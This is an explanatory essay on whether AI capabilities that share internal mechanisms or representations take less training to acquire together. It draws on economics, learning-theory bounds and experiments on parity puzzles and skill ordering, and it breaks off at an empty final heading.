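# Do shared mechanisms make separate AI capabilities easier to acquire together?

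## What does it mean for two capabilities to share a mechanism?

A single AI model may do arithmetic, write computer code and read a dozen languages. Two of these capabilities share a mechanism when the model uses at least some of the same internal computation for both. If capabilities often share mechanisms, acquiring several in one model could take far less training than acquiring each in a separate model.

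Whether capabilities share a mechanism matters when someone judges how hard a goal is from a list of the capabilities it requires. Suppose a forecaster claims that an AI system could replace a certain kind of consultant only if it could plan, program, read contracts in Japanese and catch its own mistakes. Each capability looks hard, and a reader who adds up the difficulties concludes that the whole is very hard. This is sound if each capability needs its own work, but if one piece of work serves three of them, the reader has counted it three times and the total is too high. The size of the error is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "capability", "sharing" and "work" mean.

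### Capabilities and what produces them

Here, a capability means reliable success on a described class of tasks, under stated conditions of prompting and tool use. The field has no agreed definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers usually infer a capability from success on tasks that supposedly require it, and offers two more exact definitions. Under the first, which is behavioural, a model f has capability g over domain A if f gives roughly the same outputs as g for every input in A. For example, a model can add three-digit numbers if its answers match real addition across three-digit numbers. The second identifies a capability with a function that the model implements internally. The behavioural definition suits the present question better, because the internal one would partly answer it in advance by counting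 two skills that ran on one internal function as a single capability.

The word "reliable" needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model reaches a correct solution with a fixed amount of computation. The model has practically no chance of solving some tasks, solves others often enough to rule out lucky guesses, and succeeds erratically on the rest. Any comparison of how hard capabilities are to acquire has to use the same threshold, because erratic success may be much easier to achieve than reliable success.

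The class of tasks also needs to be defined carefully, because benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't reliably show where one capability ends and the next begins. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore groups test items by the conditions and operations they involve, which can combine items from different benchmarks and separate items from the same one. If two benchmarks test the same thing under different names, a model that has mastered one will need little extra training to do well on the other, but this isn't evidence that separate capabilities share a mechanism.

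A neural network produces an AI model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that such a network passes data through layers of simple units called neurons, and that training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. Most leading models are transformers, which use an "attention" mechanism to pick out the relevant parts of the input. A component is any part of the network that researchers can examine or switch off, such as a neuron, an attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) or an MLP block (a bank of ordinary neurons between attention steps). A representation is the way a model encodes information internally, such as the pattern of activity that marks a passage as French, and several tasks may use the same one. A mechanism is the computation that produces a behaviour, and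 a circuit is a set of components that, by some test, accounts for the behaviour on a task.

Two tasks can share a mechanism without sharing all their components, and the reverse is also possible. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes instruction-following tasks that share a template but carry it out through partly different components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) points out that one attention head may serve several tasks and produce a different output for each.

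### How training pays for a capability

A training signal is whatever training rewards or corrects. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an immense amount of text. Each error slightly adjusts the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

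Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. It uses less computation than pretraining but much more human labour, since people often have to write, label or check the examples.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or code with tests. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so nobody has to demonstrate how to reach them.

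Acquiring a capability takes data, computing and human effort. A shared mechanism that halves the number of examples a model needs may not reduce the work required from human experts, so a claim that one skill makes another easier to acquire is incomplete without specifying which resource is saved.

### Joint cost, marginal cost and saving

Economists studied shared inputs in factories long before the question arose for language models. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) defines economies of scope as the cost savings that arise when a firm makes several products. It reports a 1981 result by the economists Panzar and Willig that these savings imply that the products share inputs. For example, two products may share a machine or a management team.

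Carried over to AI, the joint cost of a set of capabilities is what it takes to acquire all of them in one system. The marginal cost of a capability is the extra cost of adding it, given those the system already has. For two capabilities, A and B:

saving = cost(A) + cost(B) − cost(A and B together)

In an invented example, acquiring capability A alone takes 10 units of resources, acquiring B alone takes 10, and acquiring both together takes 13. The saving is 10 + 10 − 13 = 7. A system that already has A needs only 13 − 10 = 3 more units to acquire B, instead of 10. If acquiring both took 24 units, the saving would be −4, and adding B to a system that has A would take 14 units, more than acquiring B alone. A negative saving means interference, where training on one task damages the other and repairing the damage takes extra resources.

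Nehring and Puppe's *Modelling Cost Complementarities in Terms of Joint Production* shows where a positive saving could come from, using the example of a car maker. To build its first car, the firm pays for company overheads, the design of a product line, the design of a particular model and the production of the car itself. A second car of the same model adds only its own production cost. A different model from the same line adds its own design and production costs, but the firm has already paid for the overheads and the design of the line. In general, each shared input is counted once, however many products use it, so the saving from making two products together equals the cost of the inputs that both require. In the invented example, A and B would share 7 units of work and each need 3 more of their own, for a total of 13.

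With more than two capabilities, the total saving is no longer the sum of the pairwise savings. Suppose a third capability, C, needs the same 7 units of common work and 3 of its own. Acquiring the three separately takes 30 units of work and acquiring them together takes 16, a saving of 14. Each of the three pairs alone saves 7, so summing the pairs would give 21. This error makes the list look too easy, the opposite of the earlier error that makes lists look too hard. Nehring and Puppe call such savings "substitutive", meaning that they shrink as the range of products grows, and argue that this is the usual case.

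Sharing can reduce the total training needed only so far. If the training a capability needs alone means the least training of any kind that produces it, a system with both A and B needs at least as much as the more demanding of the two, because any training that produces both also produces that one. Ignoring interference, ten capabilities that each need 10 units of training alone might need anywhere from 10 to 100 units together. If one of the ten needs 1,000 units alone, the total is at least 1,000, however much the capabilities share.

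The analogy is imperfect. Nehring and Puppe treat a product as either made or not made, whereas a skill improves by degrees, and further practice at A may keep helping B long after A has passed its threshold. Their shared inputs can only help, so their account cannot account for interference. Savings from using one model for several tasks are also distinct from savings in training it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) speaks of economies of scope because one finished model can both draft holiday itineraries and check code for errors. This saves money for the firm that sells the model, but it does not show how much training the two capabilities required.

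### Four things that capabilities can share

In the most literal sense, two capabilities share a mechanism when they use the same internal components. If training on one task has produced an attention head that retrieves a name from earlier in the text, a second task that needs the same retrieval can use that head as it is, so the model has less left to learn. But using the same components is weak evidence that two tasks rely on the same computation. An attention head or an MLP block can hold many features (internal patterns that represent particular properties of the input), and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that two tasks relying on different features in the same block will count as sharing it. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that the facts a shared head responds to, and the effect of its output on later components,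 both change with the task.

Capabilities can also share a representation. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) considers a function, such as squaring a number, that can be written in Python or in C. A model could store each combination of function and language as its own item, or it could store functions and languages separately and combine them as needed. With twenty functions and five languages, the first method requires a hundred items and the second requires twenty-five. Adding a sixth language would take twenty more items with the first method and one more with the second. The paper proposes that models are more likely to learn the second method when many sources in the training data reuse a common mechanism, as programs in different languages do. Even then, the benefit for a new task is uncertain, because the model must still learn to read the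 representation for that task, and the task may depend on a distinction that the representation leaves out.

Two capabilities can also share a training signal, which is a looser connection. Next-token prediction corrects errors in French grammar, chess notation and Python by the same rule, so developers don't need a separate objective for each. RLVR likewise rewards correct answers in both algebra and programming, and might strengthen habits useful in both, such as checking intermediate steps. A shared signal reduces engineering work, but it may not make the capabilities easier to learn together, because the same rule can produce unrelated mechanisms when applied to different material.

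Last, one capability may be a prerequisite for another, meaning that learning it first makes the other much easier to learn, or possible to learn at all. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on an artificial puzzle and found that they learned a composite problem far more easily when the training data also contained its simpler parts. They call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and add that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad range of text. Where a prerequisite exists, it saves the most training when many later skills depend on it or when the developer wanted it anyway. Suppose a prerequisite takes 4 units of training and the skill built on it takes 6 more. The advanced skill takes 10 units by itself, and so do the two skills together, so the saving is the 4 units that the simpler skill would take separately. A trainer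 who skipped the prerequisite and trained the advanced skill directly might use 40 units, but that figure would reflect a bad method, and using it as the baseline for the advanced skill alone would inflate the saving.

Sharing can be common and still be worth little. In 1970s surveys of large American manufacturers, Koh and Raval found that two-thirds of firms reported sharing inputs across their lines of business. They estimated that halving those shared inputs would lower the average multi-product firm's revenue by only 3.4%. That figure does not transfer to neural networks, but finding that two skills have parts in common likewise leaves open how much the sharing saves.

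### Appearing together, using the same parts, and costing less

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that two capabilities appear together, that they use the same parts of the model, and that learning one makes the other easier to learn.

Test scores can indicate whether two capabilities appear together. A researcher gives many models the same tests and checks whether those that do well on one also do well on the other, or whether both skills arrive in the same release. If they do, the capabilities may share a mechanism, or a company may just as easily have bought training data for both.

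To show that two capabilities use the same parts of a model, researchers have to intervene inside it. They switch off a component or alter a representation, then check whether performance on both tasks changes as expected if they shared a computation. A drop on both tasks is weak evidence by itself, because some components are needed for almost everything the model does. The tasks may also share only a trivial part, such as the way they produce an answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares tasks that both end in a yes-or-no answer, and states that the comparison cannot separate a common way of combining evidence from a common way of producing the answer. Negative results are limited too, because a test at one point in the network may miss a representation that exists elsewhere.

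Only a comparison of training runs can directly show whether learning A reduces the training needed for B. In the cleanest design, researchers start with three identical copies of a model. They train one on A, give the second an equal amount of unrelated training in case any extra practice helps, and leave the third untouched. They then train all three on B until they reach the same level of reliability, and count the examples and computation each needed. If the copy trained on A needs less training on B than the other two, then training on one task has improved learning of another, which is called transfer. The researchers must also test A again at the end, because a model that lost A while learning B has not acquired both.

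Intervening on a finished network cannot replace this experiment. A network might need as much training to learn two skills as it would to learn each separately, and only later come to use common parts for both. Examining the finished network would reveal the shared parts but not how much training the skills took.

There are two views of how much effort developers save by building several capabilities together. In the first, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves all of them at once and adding one more capability takes little extra effort. In the second, the abilities are separate, each takes about as much effort as it would alone, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls these the "deep" and the "contingent" world in its essay *Benchmark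 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

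## How much could a shared representation save in theory?

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, has a standard model for tasks that share a representation. Researchers can use this model to calculate how much data joint learning saves, given the complexity of the shared part and of the part specific to each task.

### One shared part and many small ones

Suppose every input is a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A function h turns the long list into a short one, and each task j has its own function f_j that computes an answer from the short list. The prediction for an input x is f_j(h(x)). *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of face recognition. One network extracts facial features from everybody's photographs, and a separate final layer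 for each user matches those features to the names of that user's friends. Every photograph helps in learning h, but only a user's own photographs help in learning that user's f_j.

Baxter (1995) gave an early estimate of the saving in *Learning Model Bias*. Suppose a task needs about *a* examples if the learner already knows *h*, and about *a* + *b* if it must also learn *h*. Baxter showed that when a learner learns *t* tasks together, about *a* + *b*/*t* examples per task are enough. The total is then *at* + *b* instead of *at* + *bt*. The arithmetic is the same as for Nehring and Puppe's car maker, with *b* as the shared input.

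*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) extended the model to tasks that the learner has not yet met. These come from an "environment" of related tasks, such as telling each handwritten character from the rest. A learner that has seen enough tasks from the environment can reuse its h on new ones. For a small neural network with k shared features and W weights in the shared part, the bound is roughly k + W/t examples per task. If the features are known in advance, W is zero and extra tasks bring no saving. If the tasks have nothing of their own to learn, the number of examples needed per task is inversely proportional to t. The paper also describes an experiment in which Baxter and Bartlett trained a measure of visual similarity on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

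*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) splits the learner's error into a part from estimating the shared representation h and a part from estimating the task-specific function f_j. Training on more tasks reduces the error in h, but only more examples of task j reduce the error in f_j, so a new task always needs some examples of its own, however many others the learner has mastered.

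They also found that, with a very large number of tasks, the error bound for shared learning is √(K/d) times the usual bound for separate learning, where K is the length of the short list and d is the effective number of dimensions in the inputs. If K is 10 and d is 1,000, the ratio is 0.1. But if the long list mostly repeats a few underlying quantities, d is already close to K and a learned summary adds little.

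### The result of 2020, term by term

In Maurer and colleagues' bound for new tasks, the error in h shrinks with more training tasks but not with more examples per task. This is a drawback in practice, because people often have plenty of data on a few tasks. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, removed this limit by assuming that the inputs for all tasks come from the same source and that the training tasks are sufficiently diverse.

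Their learner first chooses h and all the task functions together to fit the training tasks as well as possible. It then freezes h and fits only one new function, f_0, to the new task.

Let H be the set of all representations that the learner could choose, and F the set of all task functions. C measures the complexity of such a set. Formally it comes from how closely members of the set can match random noise: a richer set can match more noise, so the learner needs more examples to tell a real pattern from chance. The data needed for t training tasks then scales with

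C(H) + t · C(F)

The learner needs data in proportion to C(H) once, for the shared representation, plus C(F) for each task. Once it has an accurate h, a new task needs data in proportion to C(F) alone. In the terms used earlier, C(H) + t·C(F) is the joint cost and C(F) is the marginal cost. The saving is large when h is much more complex than the task functions, and small when h is simple and each task function is complex. Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds lie towards opposite ends of that range, and the theorem doesn't show where real capabilities fall.

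The full result concerns error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the new task, beyond what even a perfect predictor would make, is at most about

(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t · C(F)) / (n · t)] + √[C(F) / m]

Here n is the number of examples for each training task and m is the number for the new task. The first term is the error due to an imperfect h. It falls as the total training data, n·t, grows, whether through more tasks or more examples of each. The second term is the error due to an imperfect f_0, and only examples of the new task reduce it. ν (the Greek letter nu) measures the diversity of the training tasks. If ν halves, the learner needs four times as much training data to keep the first term the same.

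### A linear example

Counting parameters, the numbers a learner has to set, makes the saving easier to see. Suppose each input has 1,000 features and each task is to predict a weighted sum of them. A learner that handles each task separately has to set 1,000 weights per task, or 1,000t weights for t tasks.

Now suppose every task depends on the inputs only through the same 10 weighted sums. The shared representation is a table of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 weights, and each task adds 10 weights of its own, so t tasks need 10,000 + 10t weights in total.

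| Number of tasks | Parameters, learned separately | Parameters, learned together | Separate ÷ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 |

With ten tasks, joint learning saves nothing. About 100 of its parameters are redundant, because the learner can mix the 10 sums together and unmix them in each task without changing any prediction, and this redundancy makes joint learning look slightly worse than it is. With a hundred tasks the saving is about ninefold, and the ratio approaches 100 as the number of tasks grows. Once the learner has the table, a new task needs 10 parameters instead of 1,000.

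This is a count of parameters, not a bound on the data needed. A bound has to account for noise and the required accuracy, and proofs often give looser bounds than necessary. For these sizes, one term in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound for their linear example would be 100,000, where the parameter count has 10,000.

For yes-or-no tasks that apply a cut-off to a weighted sum, however, Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that the count grows in the right way. Their measure was the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of functions can fit however the examples are labelled. With t tasks, d input features and k shared sums, the VC dimension of the joint problem is exactly t(d + 1) when there are no more than k tasks, the same as for t unrelated tasks. Beyond k tasks, it grows in proportion to dk + kt. Sharing a representation therefore gives no benefit until there are more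 than k tasks, after which the fixed dk term is spread over more tasks as they are added.

A careless baseline can make the saving look much bigger than it is. A learner with a single linear task needs only one weighted sum of the inputs, which takes 1,000 parameters, not a table of 10 sums. In the general formula, however, a learner facing one task alone must find both h and f, which suggests a total of C(H) + C(F), or 10,010 parameters here. Using that figure for each of the 100 separate tasks would inflate the saving from ninefold to ninety-onefold.

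### What the training tasks have to cover

Learning the new task from little data depends on a condition that Tripuraneni and colleagues call task diversity. The learner observes h only through the answers that the training tasks compute from it. If no training task uses some part of h, the learner cannot tell the true representation from one that gets that part wrong.

Their definition of task diversity considers how much accuracy a learner loses by using a candidate representation instead of the true one. The training tasks are diverse if the largest loss on any new task of interest is never more than the average loss on the training tasks divided by ν, plus a small allowance. A candidate that works well on the training tasks must then work well on those new tasks too.

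In the linear example, each task combines the 10 shared sums using its own 10 weights, and diversity requires that the training tasks' weight lists span all 10 dimensions. Suppose instead that all 100 training tasks give zero weight to the last three sums. The learner finds the first seven and has no evidence about the others. If a new task depends on the eighth sum, the learner has to estimate how that sum combines the 1,000 input features, which takes about 1,000 parameters, as many as it would without the earlier training. If it keeps its representation frozen, even unlimited examples of the new task won't help, because the representation doesn't include the eighth sum.

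Learning tasks together also takes fewer parameters when the tasks are similar. With seven sums in use, the 100 tasks need 7,000 + 700 = 7,700 parameters instead of 11,000. A training set can therefore allow a large saving in parameters but prepare a model poorly for tasks outside it.

Coverage can also be partial. If a few training tasks use the eighth sum weakly, ν is small but not zero, and the learner can recover that sum with enough data. Outside linear models, coverage can be harder to describe. Tripuraneni and colleagues consider tasks that share one weighted sum but apply different rising curves to it. In that setting, their guarantee applies to new curves close to a weighted average of the training curves.

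Baxter handled new tasks differently, assuming they come from the same environment as the training tasks. The resulting guarantee covers the average error across tasks but not the error on each one. If the best predictors that the learned features allow have an average error of 2% across the environment, up to a fifth of the tasks could still have an error of 10% or more. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case in which all tasks but one depend on a single input feature and the last depends on the remaining relevant features. Examples from the other tasks don't help with the last one, so it needs as much data as it would alone, although average performance across tasks may be excellent.

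### Does a common representation exist?

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that every task, old or new, applies some function in F to the same true representation h, and that h is among the representations the learner can choose. Neither Baxter nor Maurer and colleagues make this assumption, but their learner then only comes close to the best common representation available, which may work badly for the tasks.

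In the linear example, if 100 tasks have nothing in common, a representation that serves them all needs 100 sums, and its table alone has 100,000 weights, as many as separate learning. A learner restricted to 10 sums would use fewer parameters but would get many of the tasks wrong. Joint learning can do this harm even though Baxter's bound on the number of examples per task never rises as tasks are added. The bound limits only the gap between performance on the training examples and on fresh ones, and if the representation is too small for all the tasks, the learner can do equally badly on both.

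### Upper bounds and proven savings

Most of these results are upper bounds, which give an amount of data that is enough but not necessarily the minimum. If 11,000 examples are enough for joint learning and 100,000 are enough for separate learning, joint learning may still not need fewer, because a better method or proof might lower the second figure. Baxter calls the falling bound "a strong hint" that learning related tasks together should help. Proving a saving also requires showing that separate learning cannot succeed with as little data.

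Maurer and colleagues compared shared and separate learning on noiseless tasks that ask which side of a flat boundary a point lies on. Their lower bound on error covers all separate learners that don't favour a particular choice of coordinates. With 1,000 input dimensions and 100 examples, it implies that such a learner will almost always misclassify at least 28% of new points. But with 10 shared features, their upper bound on the error of shared learning is about 89% even with unlimited tasks, which is worse than guessing. The comparison therefore proves an advantage only for inputs with many more dimensions and for a very large number of tasks. The paper's safe choice for the number of tasks is well above K²d, where K is the number of shared features and d is the number of input dimensions. In this example, K²d is 100,000.

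The result from Aliakbarpour and colleagues is stronger because it gives the number of examples that is necessary as well as sufficient. They showed that the total needed for joint learning is, up to constant factors, the VC dimension divided by the square of the permitted error. Since their formula covers a single task as well as many, it establishes a saving once t is well above k. This holds for learners that must cope with any distribution of inputs. Separate learning may need fewer examples on real inputs, which would make the saving smaller.

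They also found that a learner can identify h from k + 2 examples of each task, where k is the number of shared sums. That is 12 examples in the linear case, too few to learn an accurate classifier for any single task. With k + 1 examples or fewer, some boundary nearly always fits the data perfectly, so the learner gets no information about h. One more example makes a perfect fit impossible for some representations, and the learner picks the representation that fails on the fewest tasks. However, the number of tasks required grows exponentially with k.

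### Finding the representation

These results cover the amount of data needed and leave out the computation needed to find h. Baxter explicitly sets that question aside, as do Maurer and colleagues, while Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the learner finds the best possible fit. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the error and can settle on a fit far from the best.

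Data that is sufficient in principle may be useless to a learner with limited time. Suppose that each example is a row of a million switches, and that its label records whether an odd or an even number of 10 particular switches are on. Ignoring constant factors, about 200 examples determine which 10 switches matter. A learner could find them by trying every combination, but there are more than 10^53. The best known fast methods need something like 250,000 examples. (Here "fast" means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

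Bairaktari and colleagues used this kind of puzzle to construct a family of tasks with shared features that has the same gap. A learner with unlimited time can learn the tasks jointly from a small total number of examples, but any fast joint learner needs far more if the best known fast methods for the switch puzzle cannot be improved. The same paper gives a fast joint algorithm without this problem for tasks that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, where the sum is never close to the cut-off. Given enough tasks, the number of examples this algorithm needs per task doesn't grow with the number of input features.

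The hard family is artificial, and the paper offers no evidence that language or arithmetic resembles it. Still, the paper shows that even when tasks share a simple representation, a practical learner will not necessarily find it efficiently.

### When tasks arrive one at a time

The results so far mostly assume that the learner has all the training tasks at the start. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) studies a learner that receives tasks in sequence. The tasks can come in any order, so the model does not cover cases where the learner must acquire some skills before others.

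Their algorithm keeps a current version of h. When a new task arrives, it draws a small sample and checks whether some task function works well with h frozen. If one does, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it collects a larger sample and relearns h from this task and the earlier ones that failed the check. A quantity they call the task-eluder dimension limits the number of failures. It is roughly how many tasks in a row can each reveal something new about h. For linear representations, it is proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

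In simulations with 50 tasks and little noise, the algorithm learned or relearned h about 3 times when k was 3, about 5 times when k was 5, and 8 times when k was 8. Tasks that exposed a gap in the current representation took far more resources to learn than the others. Most of these came early, so the first few tasks would overstate the average resources needed per task.

The proven bound is much less favourable than the simulation results. For T linear tasks it grows with kT + dk³, so the overhead for learning h in the earlier example is 1,000,000 instead of the 10,000 in the parameter count. If separate learning takes 1,000 per task, the algorithm would break even only after about 1,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues did not aim for the tightest bound, and their simulations used smaller samples than the theorem requires.

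The algorithm also has to know the lowest error that any predictor could reach on each task. Otherwise, it cannot easily tell whether a poor result comes from a bad representation or from noise in the data. For noisy linear tasks with d input features, Wang and colleagues show that when the noise level is unknown, no test can reliably tell an adequate representation from a badly inadequate one using fewer than some constant times √d examples. If d is 1,000, √d is about 32, while a task that fits the existing representation has only 10 parameters to learn. Checking that an old representation suits a new task may therefore take more data than learning the task with it.

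## Must some skills be learned before others?

The results on shared representations do not address whether some skills are prerequisites for others. Networks can learn skills in a regular order even when no skill depends on another, for example because some appear more often in the training data, so a regular order alone does not show that one skill is a prerequisite for another.

### Independent skills that improve together

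A language model's average error falls smoothly with more training, yet individual abilities can appear suddenly. To explain both, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which they call quanta. The network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, falling by a constant factor whenever the rank doubles. The network learns each quantum abruptly, but at different times throughout training, so its average error falls smoothly. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes the more useful quanta as being learned first.

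Suppose that the kth most common skill appears with frequency proportional to 1/k², and that the network must see each skill a fixed number of times to learn it. The network then needs 100 times as much text to learn skill 10 as to learn skill 1, and 10,000 times as much to learn skill 100. Every hundredfold increase in text lets it learn ten times as many skills, which cuts both the total frequency of the missing skills and the avoidable error to about a tenth.

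Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, observed this pattern in a small network. They trained it on 64 separate puzzles, with the rth puzzle appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/r. The error on each puzzle dropped abruptly, at different times for different puzzles, while the average error took 22.6 times as long to fall as the error on a typical single puzzle. The rank correlation between a puzzle's frequency and the time the network took to learn it was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network always learned more frequent puzzles first. In four repeat runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Frequency therefore explains much, but not all, of the order.

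If language models learn in this way, many skills will improve together even though they share no quanta. For example, a French test might draw on 50 quanta and a chess test on 50 others, spread over the same range of frequencies. The more text a model is trained on, the more quanta it learns from each set. The two scores therefore rise together across models, and a researcher who saw only the scores might suspect a common ability.

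Learning such skills together also doesn't reduce the number of examples a model needs. It saves data only compared with the wasteful approach of training on unfiltered documents separately for each skill. Suppose two skills each need 1,000 examples, and one appears in every hundredth document and the other in every thousandth. A model must train on a million documents to learn the rarer skill. Those documents include 10,000 examples of the more common skill, so learning that skill seems to need no extra data. But a developer who could pick out the relevant documents would need 1,000 for each skill and 2,000 for both, whether the model learned them together or separately.

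The evidence that language models work like this is tentative. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients (the directions in which its errors would push its weights) to sort its behaviour into skills automatically. The frequencies of those skills roughly followed the power law the theory predicts. However, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that quanta found this way often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

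### A puzzle made of smaller puzzles

The quantization model leaves out any dependence between skills. *On the creation of narrow AI*, by Michaud and colleagues, uses an artificial task that includes it, called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number.

Each input consists of control bits, which indicate the task, and random task bits. In a simple task, which the paper calls atomic, the network must output the parity of a few fixed task bits, and it has to learn from examples which bits those are. When several control bits are on, the task is composite, and the answer is the parity of all the bits that the corresponding atomic tasks use.

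In a small version with six task bits, atomic task A uses bits 1 and 4, and atomic task B uses bits 2 and 6.

| Task | Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Ones among them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 101101 | 1, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 01 | 101101 | 2, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 11 | 101101 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 |

A network that already has the two atomic answers, 0 and 1, can ignore the six task bits and take the parity of those answers, which is again 1.

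Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with different random starting weights, on an equal mixture of five tasks. Four were atomic tasks that each depended on four of the 64 task bits, and the fifth was a composite task that combined all four and so depended on 16 bits. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the composite task, typically within the first 200 million. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. Composite examples made up a fifth of the mixture, so a typical successful network had seen at most about 40 million of them when it learned the task, compared with 2 billion for each network trained on the composite task alone.

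A 16-bit parity is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. The missing bit reverses the answer half the time, so training gives the network almost no indication that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The paper suggests that a network trained on the mixture computes the four atomic parities in its first layer of hidden neurons and then takes the parity of those four results in its second. It would then solve five 4-bit problems instead of having to find all 16 bits at once.

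Networks with a single hidden layer have no second layer to combine the results in. As the explanation predicts, they did worse. Of the 40 networks, 19 learned the composite task, and they learned it much more slowly. But single-layer networks still learned faster from the mixture than from composite examples alone, so broad training must help in some way that composition does not explain.

Michaud and colleagues are cautious about generalising from this result. They call the puzzle contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also say that narrow data is enough to train a specialised model in many fields. In another of their experiments, networks learned to classify handwritten even digits without seeing any odd ones. Parity is also an extreme case, because partial knowledge is useful in most skills. For example, a reader who knows half the words in a French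 sentence can guess more of its meaning than one who knows none.

Where such a chain exists, a developer who trains the composite skill also gets the atomic skills it requires, without training them separately.

### Learning in sequence without dependence

A network may also learn unrelated skills one after another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after mastering the more common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

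Their explanation is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. Some optimisers use only the direction in which each weight should move and ignore the strength of the error signal. While the network is still learning the frequent task, that task sets the direction for almost every weight. Once the network has mastered it, the errors on that task vanish, and the rare task sets the direction instead, with the weights still moving at full speed. Adam, a popular optimiser, behaves partly like this. With plain gradient descent, by contrast, learning time grows roughly in proportion to a task's rarity.

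In the simplest version of their theory, the domino model, skills differ enormously in frequency, and the network learns them one at a time, taking equally long over each. Suppose four skills have frequencies in the ratio 1,000 : 100 : 10 : 1, and the most common takes one unit of time to learn. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the network would learn the rarest after 1,000 units, but in the domino model it does so after four. In tests on unrelated parity tasks, with the Adam optimizer at its best settings, the rate of improvement tended to fall between the two predictions. Even in the domino model, each added skill takes a full unit of time, so learning the skills together saves no time compared with learning each from its own data.

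Sharing weights can even lengthen training. In the domino model, skills are learned one after another because they all use the same weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues calculate that if each skill had its own portion of the weights, the time to learn n skills would grow with √n instead of n, so 100 skills would take 10 units of time instead of 100. They add that dividing the weights this way may not be very useful in practice, because nobody knows in advance how to divide a complex task into skills.

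A network may learn one task after others because that task builds on them or because it is harder. In an experiment designed to tell these explanations apart, a network learned three tasks from strings of 32 bits: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four of those bits. It began to learn the four-bit task right after it had mastered both two-bit tasks, but either explanation could account for that order. A control therefore replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally frequent and involves as many bits but does not build on the two-bit tasks. The network took much longer to learn the replacement, so it must have been using the two-bit results, at least indirectly, to learn the original.

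A rare skill can also be learned before more common ones if they depend on it. In a simulation of three skills where each relied on the one before, the rarest was learned first because the other two could not be learned until it was.

### Arrows between skills

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), by Mayee Chen and colleagues, represents dependence between skills as a graph. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B, so B may still be learnable without A. A developer can use the graph to decide which examples to include in training and in what proportions.

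The benefits of choosing training examples by skill vary by task. In one experiment, a language model received further training on a collection of written tasks. Compared with choosing examples at random, the *Skill-it!* method reduced the model's error from 2.297 to 2.158 on checking answers and from 1.965 to 1.895 on understanding questions. On detecting toxic language, the error was 3.129 with the method and 3.106 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On describing code in words, the method cut the error from 0.246 to 0.223, but sampling evenly across skills cut it further, to 0.178. The gain almost vanished on tasks outside the training set. On judging whether a question can be answered, for example, the error fell only from 3.048 to 3.043.

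These error figures do not convert directly into data saved. Still, the improvements are small compared with the effect in the parity puzzle, where including the simpler tasks determined whether a network learned the composite task at all.

### The price of combining skills

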